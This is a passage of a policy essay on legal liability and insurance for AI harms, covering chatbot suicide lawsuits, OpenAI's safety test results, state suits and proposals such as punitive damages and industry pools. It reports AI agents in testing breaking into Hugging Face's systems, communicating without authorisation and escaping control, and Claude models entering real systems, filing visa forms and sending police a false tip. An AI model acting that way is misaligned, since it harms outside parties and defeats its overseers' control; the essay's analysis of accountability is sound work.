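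When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, nearly three weeks before the Raines sued, it was already developing better tests and stronger safeguards for users in emotional distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that the technical document published with the model mentioned this work. The Raines' lawsuit therefore did not start the project that led to the October update. Garcia's might have contributed, since OpenAI's lawyers presumably knew about it.

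The lawsuit may well have sped up OpenAI's safety improvements. A week after the filing, the company set out plans for the next 120 days and promised "a focused effort" to launch as many of the improvements as possible that year. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models that followed the safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI introduced parental controls before the end of September.

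The Raines also allege that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material, and chose not to use it to stop conversations about self-harm. If that is true, it supports the case for liability, because copyright owners were already suing OpenAI by then and no family had sued it over a suicide. But mistakenly refusing to reproduce song lyrics does little damage, while abruptly ending a conversation with a suicidal person could itself be harmful.

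Caution also had drawbacks for OpenAI. In mid-October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive because of mental-health concerns, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many other users. He said OpenAI could now relax the restrictions in most cases and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Three weeks later, seven more people or families sued. The announcement suggests that OpenAI was trying to limit the restrictions to the users most likely to need them. Age prediction, introduced in January 2026, fits that approach because it let OpenAI restrict teenagers without restricting everybody.

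But several of the lawsuits concern adults, including Soelberg and a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas. Parental controls and age prediction would not have helped either of them, but changing the model's replies or withdrawing GPT-4o sooner could have. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. AI companies routinely drop old models, so the withdrawal is poor evidence that OpenAI was responding to the lawsuits.

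Companies that families had not sued provide a rough comparison. In August 2025, after Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, Meta said it would train the chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters. At that point, no family had sued Meta over a suicide linked to those chatbots, which suggests that bad publicity and the threat of regulation can produce similar changes. But Meta is far from an ideal control, because it was facing many lawsuits over the effects of its social networks on teenagers and had seen what happened to Character.AI. Anthropic does not allow under-18s to use its Claude chatbot, so it had little reason to build parental controls.

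### Did ChatGPT's replies improve?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that, in real use, the rate of replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of the company's standards dropped by 65%. The company compared its August 15 model, which predates the Raines' lawsuit, with the one it deployed on October 3, after the suit was filed.

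OpenAI also tested both versions, using AI models to grade the replies. The results below are converted from its published scores. They overstate how often ChatGPT failed in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose prompts that were likely to produce bad replies.

| Subject of the test | Unsafe replies, August | Unsafe replies, October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 49.3% | 2.4% | down 95% |
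| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 72.7% | 7.4% | down 90% |
| Exploitative sexual content | 21.5% | 9.0% | down 58% |
| Self-harm: user's intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | down 47% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | down 44% |
| Non-violent hate | 20.0% | 14.7% | down 27% |
| Personal data | 12.4% | 9.2% | down 26% |
| Threatening harassment | 34.7% | 29.4% | down 15% |
| Extremism | 6.7% | 7.5% | up 12% |

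ChatGPT improved much more on the subjects of the lawsuits than on hate, harassment or extremism. A general upgrade would probably have raised the scores more evenly, so OpenAI seems to have concentrated on emotional distress. This does not show whether the lawsuits or other pressures prompted the change, since reporters and the FTC were asking about the same subjects. ChatGPT also improved more on exploitative sexual content than on self-harm, although sexual content was not the main complaint against OpenAI.

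The two largest improvements are the least reliable, because OpenAI wrote those tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The August version was therefore bound to score poorly, and almost any different model would have looked better. The self-harm tests, which were older, suggest that unsafe replies fell by a little under half, which is substantial but less than the 65% that OpenAI estimated for real conversations.

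Clinicians reviewed 630 replies to difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide and found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. Having people review the replies was better than relying on another AI model, but OpenAI had recruited the clinicians, and experts agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. GPT-4o was more than a year old, so some of the improvement probably came with the original GPT-5, which was released before the Raines sued.

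An independent audit would be more convincing. It could test the August and October versions, and models from companies that nobody had sued, with the same undisclosed prompts. If the other companies' models improved just as much over the same months, the lawsuit against OpenAI would look less important as a cause. Auditors would also need to test long conversations, since people like Soelberg spent hundreds of hours with the chatbot and a model may behave well for only the first few exchanges. OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in long conversations, but this estimate also came from its own tests.

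Testing ChatGPT's replies cannot show how many lives the changes saved. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Most would not have died whatever ChatGPT replied, and some may have found it helpful. The trials involve the same uncertainty, because many things contribute to a suicide and a family has to persuade a jury that the chatbot was an important cause.

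### Small cases against a very large company

The cases are at an early stage. On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge decided to handle the California cases together. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13, while National Law Review counts 12. In April, a federal judge refused to pause the suit by Soelberg's estate while the state cases proceeded, but did not decide whether ChatGPT was a product. By late July, OpenAI faced about two dozen suits, and the families' lawyers expected 50 or more. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years.

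Fifty verdicts of $10 million each would cost OpenAI $500 million, or about 0.06% of its value. Investors have valued the company at more than $850 billion, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). A valuation is not cash, and verdicts could be much larger, but the cases filed so far do not threaten the company. The main financial danger is that many more people could sue. Handling the cases together makes more lawsuits likely, because families can share the cost of obtaining documents and hiring experts, and a victory for one would encourage others.

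Some of the plaintiffs never used ChatGPT. Adams's estate is suing over her killing by her son, and a victim of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University has also sued. Polinsky and Shavell's doubts about product liability do not apply to victims like these.

### The states' cases

State attorneys general can seek much larger sums. Oregon sued OpenAI for $2.035 billion on November 17, 2026, according to *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026). About one American in 80 lives in Oregon, so if every state won as much per resident as Oregon is seeking, OpenAI would owe roughly $160 billion, almost a fifth of its valuation. Even OpenAI's investors would notice a threat of that size, though states rarely win everything they ask for.

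Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging deceptive practices and a public nuisance. It wants the court to order changes to the company's conduct and hold Altman personally liable. A sum that is trivial to OpenAI could matter a lot to an individual, although companies often cover such costs for their executives.

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of falsely calling its products safe, particularly for children. The states also accuse it of using sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

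The states' deception claims avoid two of the families' main difficulties. The states can win those claims even if ChatGPT is a service, and they do not have to show that the chatbot caused a particular death. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that no specific incident in the state had prompted his suit.

A company can reduce its exposure to deception claims by making its product safer or by promising less. The states criticise OpenAI for failing to keep a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and they quote its admissions about misbehaving agents. Cautious lawyers at other AI companies might therefore advise them to make no such pledges and publish fewer of their failures. Customers and researchers would then know less about the risks. Courts could limit this effect by counting honest disclosure in a company's favour.

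Oregon's suit also covers ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026. OpenAI automatically places users in this version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a chatbot that should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents who link their accounts can set hours when the chatbot is unavailable and receive some safety alerts.

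Oregon alleges that teenagers can easily get round the safeguards. According to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), the state also says this version did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI had promised alerts only in "limited high-risk situations", so it may have kept its promise even if it sent no alert. The court may then have to decide whether parents who read about the new protections would have understood how limited the alerts were.

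## Who pays when AI causes a disaster: liability as a substitute for approval

Each lawsuit over self-harm concerns one victim or a small group. In September 2026, senior figures in and around the Trump administration argued that liability could also control much larger dangers from AI, and that the government did not need to approve models before release.

In an essay on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading labs to slow down together. David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI czar until March and still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers, answered the same day. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the labs to go ahead and slow down, but to stop seeking relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also told them to stop demanding an approval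 process that would supersede product liability. In his view, lawsuits and market pressure already disciplined them. He thought the fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

On September 15, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee to be wary of exempting AI companies from liability. He said the best guarantee of safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Wright, 2026, *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). A week later, Bessent imagined a lab employee warning of a 10% chance of extinction while the lab asked the government to take over its liability. He promised to refuse such a request (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). The example suits liability poorly, because nobody could sue after an extinction.

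### What the labs had asked for

Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", because competitors who agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. Under such a waiver, somebody injured by an AI system could still sue the developer. Amodei also wanted the government to help make safety standards legally binding. OpenAI, which had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, said it did not think a waiver was necessary. Bessent's description best matched an Illinois bill that OpenAI had supported in April.

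Sacks had a better point about approval. If a regulator approves a model that later causes harm, the developer will cite the approval in court, and legislators could make it a complete defence. But they could instead let approval count in the developer's favour without deciding the case. Shavell favoured combining regulation with liability in most situations, and Sacks did not explain why the government would have to choose between them.

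The administration had been less enthusiastic about liability in the spring. *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026) reports that on March 20 the White House recommended barring states from making developers pay when third parties break the law with their models. This would remove state liability for some of the disasters people fear most, such as a terrorist using a model to sabotage a power grid.

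### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI found out days later from Hugging Face. These details come from a complaint by California's attorney general, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

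Hugging Face was the obvious victim and could have claimed the cost of investigating the attack and repairing its systems, but the suits that followed came from others. On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law and the state's laws against unauthorised computer access. LASST alleges that OpenAI disabled its agents' cyber guardrails and gave them tasks they could not solve as intended. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST wants an injunction to prevent further break-ins.

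The weak point in LASST's case is its claim that it was injured. It says it had to divert work and resources to deal with the incident, and a court may find that harm too remote from the attack. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

The suit depends heavily on what OpenAI knew. LASST alleges that the company knew its agents were running amok without proper safeguards (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI's report on the attack may help the plaintiffs. Rep. Casar's office notes in a letter that, according to the report, an internal team saw the models communicating without authorisation in late May but did not escalate the problem. That would have given OpenAI at least a month's warning, which makes it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

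California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. As a public official, he does not need to show that he suffered a loss. Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes his claim that the company ran its tests "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has. Common practice usually helps a defendant accused of negligence, but courts can find a whole industry careless.

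Bonta wants an injunction, the surrender of profits, and fines of $2,500 per violation. The fines would total $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled Californians. The strength of the deterrent therefore depends on how the court counts violations, which it has not yet decided.

On September 28, Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. Such an injunction could restrict OpenAI far more than a fine. If a judge granted it, the lawsuit would produce the kind of halt that Sacks and Bessent hoped liability would make unnecessary, and the judge would have no technical staff.

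### Anthropic's breaches

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched the records of more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity tests. On July 30, it announced that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that two of the three had not noticed. Those two could not have sued until Anthropic told them. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with Irregular, its partner in the tests, had left internet access available. A victim might therefore have had to sue both companies and leave them to dispute how much each owed.

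On October 9, Anthropic published a report on further incidents. A model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The department processed none of them. Another Claude model had sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

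Anyone who sued over these incidents would probably recover little. The city of Philadelphia might claim the cost of some staff time. The federal government called the use of its systems "fraudulent", but fraud normally requires an intent to deceive, and there is no sign that anybody at Anthropic wanted the model to send false forms. Negligence fits better, because Anthropic had told the model that sent the tip not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A jury might well find that careless but see almost no loss to compensate.

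On the day of Anthropic's report, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had recently created, told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It said the process was "not optional" but named no penalty for ignoring it. Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand, but legal experts doubt that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough to support such intervention, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

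The task force held its first official meeting on October 15, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, which ends in mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, although one of the leaders is to build a system for labs to report incidents.

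An enforceable duty to report would make liability work better. Philadelphia's police learned of the false tip on October 7, nine days after Anthropic discovered it and more than eleven weeks after the model sent it. A lab that searches its records and publishes what it finds now gives evidence to people who may sue it, so it has less to fear if it never looks. A reporting rule with penalties would reduce the advantage of not looking, especially if it also required labs to search their records.

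### Whose fault is it?

These incidents are simpler than many future cases will be, because each lab was both the model's developer and its deployer, the company or person that puts it to use. When the developer and deployer are different, courts have few precedents for dividing the blame.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* gives an example from Australia. A man asked his AI agent for a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed another customer. That customer could blame the man, the business that built the agent or the developer of the underlying model. If the developer had released the model for anyone to download, it might have no contract with any of them and no way to withdraw the model.

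A law that California's governor signed in 2025 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, but victims may still have to prove that somebody was careless. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. A victim would then have to prove fault in a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards while the industry is still working out what good practice looks like. Calo nevertheless thinks negligence law can encourage better testing, as it has in computer security.

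Proving fault may not require anyone to explain how a model works. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, points out that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from the event itself. This inference works when everyone agrees on what the machine should have done. It would be less useful if a model gave the same accurate chemistry lesson to a million students and one of them used it to make a poison.

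In the chemistry case, the court would have to separate the product's design from the user's conduct, which Tran thinks is hard when a model's output depends on both. A law requiring a chatbot to have a crisis protocol is plainly about design. A law requiring a company to keep monitoring its users, and to adapt its safeguards to what they do, looks more like making the company responsible for their conduct. Tran expects that if Congress adopted the White House's recommendation, states would prefer narrow requirements that are easier to defend in court. Those may be clearer, but they would probably miss dangers that lawmakers hadn't foreseen.

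### Europe's new rule for software

From December 9, 2026, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will treat software, including AI systems, as a product subject to strict liability. Victims will still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused them damage. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided the victim shows that it is likely.

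The directive would not have helped Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim under it, for death, injury, or damage to property or data that they do not use purely for work. OpenAI also had not put the agents on the market and was testing them internally. The new rules cover only products that reach the market after they take effect, so it may be years before courts show how they apply to a frontier model.

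Constantin presents the directive as evidence that Europe reached the same conclusion about liability as Sacks, but European legislators added liability to regulation, whereas Sacks wanted it instead of an approval process. The EU's AI Act lets regulators fine companies that break its rules, and stricter requirements for high-risk systems are still to come.

### Bills to widen or narrow liability

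The AI LEAD Act would bring American law closer to Europe's. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. The text in the Congressional Record (2025) defines AI systems as products and would let victims sue developers for negligence, inadequate warnings or broken promises about a product. It would also make developers strictly liable for harm from unreasonably dangerous defects, including harm to people who never bought the product. A model's "unexpected skills or behaviors" would count as part of its design, so a developer could not disclaim responsibility for an ability because it was unexpected. A court could consider a model's compliance with safety regulations but still find the model defective.

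The bill also divides responsibility between developers and deployers. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or caused harm by deliberately misusing it. It could also be liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. A hospital would therefore have a financial reason to avoid buying AI from a start-up that a large judgment could bankrupt. But victims would be no better off if the hospital could not pay either.

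Another Senate bill would narrow liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025 to protect developers whose tools are used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. A developer that published certain technical information would be immune from many suits over mistakes made with its tool, while the professional would remain responsible to the patient or client. This makes sense for errors that a competent doctor would catch, but less sense for a fault that only the developer could have found.

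Congress has passed neither bill. The AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. After the Hugging Face attack, Axios still described federal AI legislation as slow-moving.

Illinois's SB 3444 would limit AI developers' liability for the largest disasters. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill covers models trained with more than $100 million of computing power. It defines "critical harms" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, property damage of at least $1 billion, or the use of AI to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The bill would protect a developer that had published safety and transparency reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. In mid-September 2026, Wright still described the measure as a proposal.

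Under these thresholds, a developer could owe less by causing more damage. A careless developer that caused $900 million of property damage could owe all of it, while one that caused $1.1 billion might owe nothing because it was careless but not reckless. As supporters could point out, liability does little to deter a $10 trillion disaster, which no company could pay for. But the bill would also remove the threat of damages for a wide range of harms that a large lab could afford.

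### What the lobbying shows

OpenAI said it supported the Illinois bill because the bill focused on serious risks without keeping AI from people and businesses. It also warned against a patchwork of state laws, and the bill would have given way to overlapping federal legislation. These reasons may be sincere, but a company has more reason to support a limit on its liability if it thinks it might otherwise have to pay. OpenAI's position is therefore some evidence that labs take the threat of damages seriously, which Sacks's argument requires.

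Support for a bill is weak evidence, because it costs very little. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent $50 million on federal lobbying across all subjects in the first nine months of 2025. Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver also doesn't show that Anthropic fears suits from victims.

A lab that fears liability may also spend money on lobbying instead of safety. Suppose it faces a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion judgment, an expected cost of $100 million a year. A safety programme that halved the chance would be worth $50 million a year to the lab, while a law that abolished the liability would be worth $100 million a year and might have to be passed only once. Liability can replace approval only if legislators keep refusing such requests, so Bessent's promise to refuse them was important even though he misdescribed what Amodei wanted.

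### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed making labs pay for the risk of disasters whose damages they could never afford. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that when a small accident reveals a risk of a much larger one, the court should add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The lab would then pay before any disaster large enough to bankrupt it or leave no working court to order payment.

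Suppose a lab with $50 billion releases a model with a flaw that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, but the lab could pay only a twentieth of the damages, so its expected liability is $5 million. The same flaw has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $10 million accident. To make the lab pay for the other $95 million of expected harm, a court would have to add $9.5 billion in punitive damages if the smaller accident happened, because there is only a 1% chance that it will.

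| Lab's expected cost | Ordinary damages | With punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller accident | $0.1 million | $95.1 million |
| Disaster | $5 million | $5 million |
| Total | $5.1 million | $100.1 million |
| Saving if a precaution halves both risks | $2.55 million | $50.05 million |

If the precaution costs $20 million, the lab buys it only under Weil's rule.

The attack on Hugging Face is the sort of case he has in mind, since the damage was limited but the loss of control could have been much worse. However, to calculate the punitive award, a jury would need to know the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If it put the chance at 1 in 1,000, the award would be $95 billion, more than the lab owns. At 1 in 100,000, it would be $950 million. Estimates by experts on AI risk differ by more than this factor of 100.

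American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. In the example, they are 950 times the compensation. Punitive damages of nine times the compensation would be $90 million, which adds only $0.9 million to the lab's expected cost, too little to make the precaution worth buying. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, while Weil would apply them to companies that had merely created the risk. His proposal would therefore probably need new legislation, and it might not survive a constitutional challenge.

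The rule could also encourage a lab to prevent or conceal the small accidents without reducing the large risk. In the example, a filter that halved only the smaller risk would save the lab about $48 million without making the disaster any less likely. Weil proposes concentrating punitive damages on the accidents whose prevention would most reduce the larger danger, but the jury would then have to estimate that reduction too. And if no smaller accident comes before the disaster, the court cannot impose the award in time.

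### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes that when a lab causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the other frontier labs should pay the rest. He bases this on the state guaranty associations through which American insurers cover a failed insurer's claims. Each lab's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

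If labs had to cover the damages a rival couldn't pay, they would have a reason to watch one another. Suppose a lab with $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $400 billion of harm, and a $1 billion precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would save the lab only $500 million in expected damages, so the lab would not buy it. But it would save the lab's rivals $1.5 billion between them, since they would have to cover the other $300 billion if the harm occurred. They could pay for the precaution themselves and still come out ahead. Labs would also have a reason to give away their best safety tools, which they can't easily profit from at present.

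A lab might take less care if it expects its rivals to pay for the harm it causes. Friedman's main solution is to make them pay only after the responsible lab has run out of money, so that it loses as much as it would today. He is reluctant to insist on this, because bankruptcy could interrupt useful safety research or put the lab's staff and technology in worse hands. The rivals could instead lend the money and recover it over time. He also argues that the present system has the same problem, except that the public bears the losses a lab can't pay.

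His formula for dividing the bill is less convincing, because computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure how big a lab is. A large, careful lab could owe more than a small, reckless one, and spending more on safety would not reduce its share. A better formula would have to measure how well each lab manages its risks, and regulators and insurers lack that information too.

Even the whole industry might not have enough money. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Five labs that could each raise $500 billion would cover less than a sixth of that, and they would struggle to raise so much just after an AI disaster had frightened their investors. Foreign labs might refuse to pay at all. The arrangement would work better for a disaster the size of Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage. Friedman acknowledges that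 the arrangement would also depend on courts finding the first lab liable.

The labs would have to negotiate safety standards and inspect one another's work, which raises the antitrust problem again. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably be legal, but he suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. Sacks wanted to rely on liability and refuse such exemptions. But if the whole industry is to pay the largest damages, the labs will need permission to discuss how to avoid them.

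## Insurance: workplaces, nuclear plants, cyberattacks and AI

Under Friedman's plan, each frontier lab might have to pay for its rivals' disasters, which would give it a reason to watch them. An insurer has the same reason to watch its customers, and it does not compete with them. Insurers have used prices and inspections to prevent accidents in some industries, but in others they have done little more than collect premiums and pay claims.

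### How an insurer can reduce risk, and why it may not

The company in the earlier example could cut its expected harm from $100 million to $20 million with a $20 million precaution. Suppose the law makes it buy full cover, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the harm it expects. If the insurer can check for the precaution, taking it lowers the premium by $80 million, so the company takes it. If the insurer cannot check and charges $60 million either way, the company saves $20 million by skipping the precaution. Without insurance, a company with plenty of assets would have taken the precaution.

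Besides setting prices, insurers can inspect a customer, require particular safeguards, leave the customer to pay the first part of any loss, and refuse a claim if the customer broke the terms. Trout adds that they sometimes lobby for stricter regulation, much as car insurers went to court over airbags.

Insurers can also pay for research that no single customer would fund. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, describes how American fire insurers backed an electrical testing laboratory in 1894, when wiring was new and set fire to buildings they covered. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark is now on billions of products. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, give a more recent example, the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims. Doctors used the data to learn how to avoid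 common errors, which helped reduce deaths sharply.

Competition discourages all of this. An insurer that sends engineers to every customer has to charge for them, and a rival that sends only a questionnaire can offer a lower price. Research is even harder to justify, because competitors can use the results for free. Trout notes that insurers have also underpriced risks to win customers, and have encouraged customers to protect themselves in court through superficial compliance or by hiding information, neither of which prevents accidents.

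### Workers' compensation

Between 1911 and 1921, 43 American states passed workers' compensation laws, which entitle injured employees to payment whether or not the employer was careless. Employers buy insurance to cover the cost, and those with bad accident records pay higher premiums, especially if they are large.

Viscusi and Moore (1989) used data from 1982 to study how deaths at work varied with workers' compensation benefits in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*. They estimated that death rates would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation, and concluded that higher premiums made employers careful enough to outweigh any moral hazard. Viscusi's *Job Safety* gives a figure of 27%, which would mean the system prevents about a fifth of the deaths that would otherwise occur. But that estimate assumes nothing would replace workers' compensation. In practice, injured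 workers would go back to suing their employers, and some workers would demand higher wages for dangerous jobs, so the real effect is probably smaller.

Viscusi contrasts this with the federal government's workplace safety rules, which have reduced injuries by 2 to 4% at most. This seems to favour incentives over rules, but employers paid $26 billion in premiums in 2001, while federal penalties for breaking the safety rules came to $149 million in 2002. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how well rules with large fines would work. The insurance estimate is also for deaths, while the estimate for the rules is for injuries. Most modern studies find that more generous benefits are associated with more non-fatal injuries, although some of the increase may only be better reporting.

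In its early years, workers' compensation insurance apparently led to more deaths in coal mines. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, report that the new laws were associated with a 28% higher death rate in coal mining, in data from 23 states between 1903 and 1930. This was even though insurers inspected mines or reviewed accident records and charged safer mines lower premiums, as they are supposed to in theory, and some mine owners added safety training and first-aid teams.

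Miners controlled the main danger in their work, which was roof falls. Mines paid them by the ton, and a miner who stopped to prop up the roof lost time he could have spent loading coal. Under the old law, a miner hurt by a roof fall would probably have received little or nothing, because the employer could blame the miner's carelessness. Once he could count on compensation, he had less reason to stop. The owner could have hired supervisors to check every remote part of the mine, but paying the claims was cheaper. In factories, by contrast, a foreman could watch sixty men at once, and a metal guard over a blade was cheap. One study found that deaths from machinery fell after the laws passed, though a reanalysis found a smaller effect that might have been due to chance.

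Insurance therefore seems to work best when the policyholder can control the danger cheaply. A frontier lab can cheaply cut off a model's internet access during a test, but it has no cheap way to supervise what millions of people do with a model they have downloaded.

Customers can also mislead the insurer. *The Wages of Irregular Tasks* (Makowsky and Bacon, 2023) studied accident investigations and found signs that, to lower their premiums, many employers describe workers as having safer jobs than they do. An AI company could similarly describe a risky use of its model as routine.

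### Nuclear power

Private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear reactors at a price utilities could afford, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report, describes the Act's three layers: each operator's own insurance, a pool that the whole industry pays into after an accident, and federal backing beyond both. In 2024 the first layer was $500 million per site. If damage exceeded that, every operator would owe up to about $166 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened, for a total of roughly $16 billion across both layers. The Act caps the industry's liability at that total, and Congress would have to decide who pays for any further damage.

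This is close to what Friedman proposes for AI. But the maximum contribution is the same for every reactor, so an operator cannot reduce it by running a safer plant.

The nuclear industry began policing itself more seriously after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The plant's owner had $300 million of property insurance, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion. Within months, utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 1980 they set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, owned by its customers. The mutual pays for damage to members' plants and for replacement electricity during long shutdowns. INPO sends a team, including experienced staff from other utilities, to inspect and grade each plant about every two years. The mutual requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when setting premiums. Chief executives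 also hear one another's grades in private meetings, which may matter more to some of them than the premium.

American reactors produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably contributed to these improvements, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities had their own reasons to keep expensive plants running.

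One case suggests that the inspectors needed the regulator. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the utility a scathing report, and the utility's president resigned.

AI labs differ from nuclear utilities in two ways that matter for insurance. The utilities' mutual insurer covers its members' own losses, and a serious accident destroys a reactor worth billions of dollars, so the owner and the insurer both want to prevent one. An AI model that harms strangers may still work well for the lab that owns it. Most utilities in 1980 also had regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by teaching one another how to run a plant safely. Frontier labs compete for the same customers, and a similar arrangement would have them sending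 inspectors into a rival's offices.

### Cyber insurance

In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought together experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. The government hoped that insurers would study claims to learn which defences worked, then offer discounts to companies that used them. Policies renew every year, so insurers' requirements could keep pace with hackers better than federal rules.

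Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that the cyber-insurance market grew but mostly failed to improve security. Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, and paid little attention to its defences. They sent long questionnaires asking, for instance, whether the company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). A company could truthfully say yes while leaving old accounts unprotected. Properly inspecting a large computer network takes money and expertise, and insurers trying to win business in a fast-growing market had little wish to commit either.

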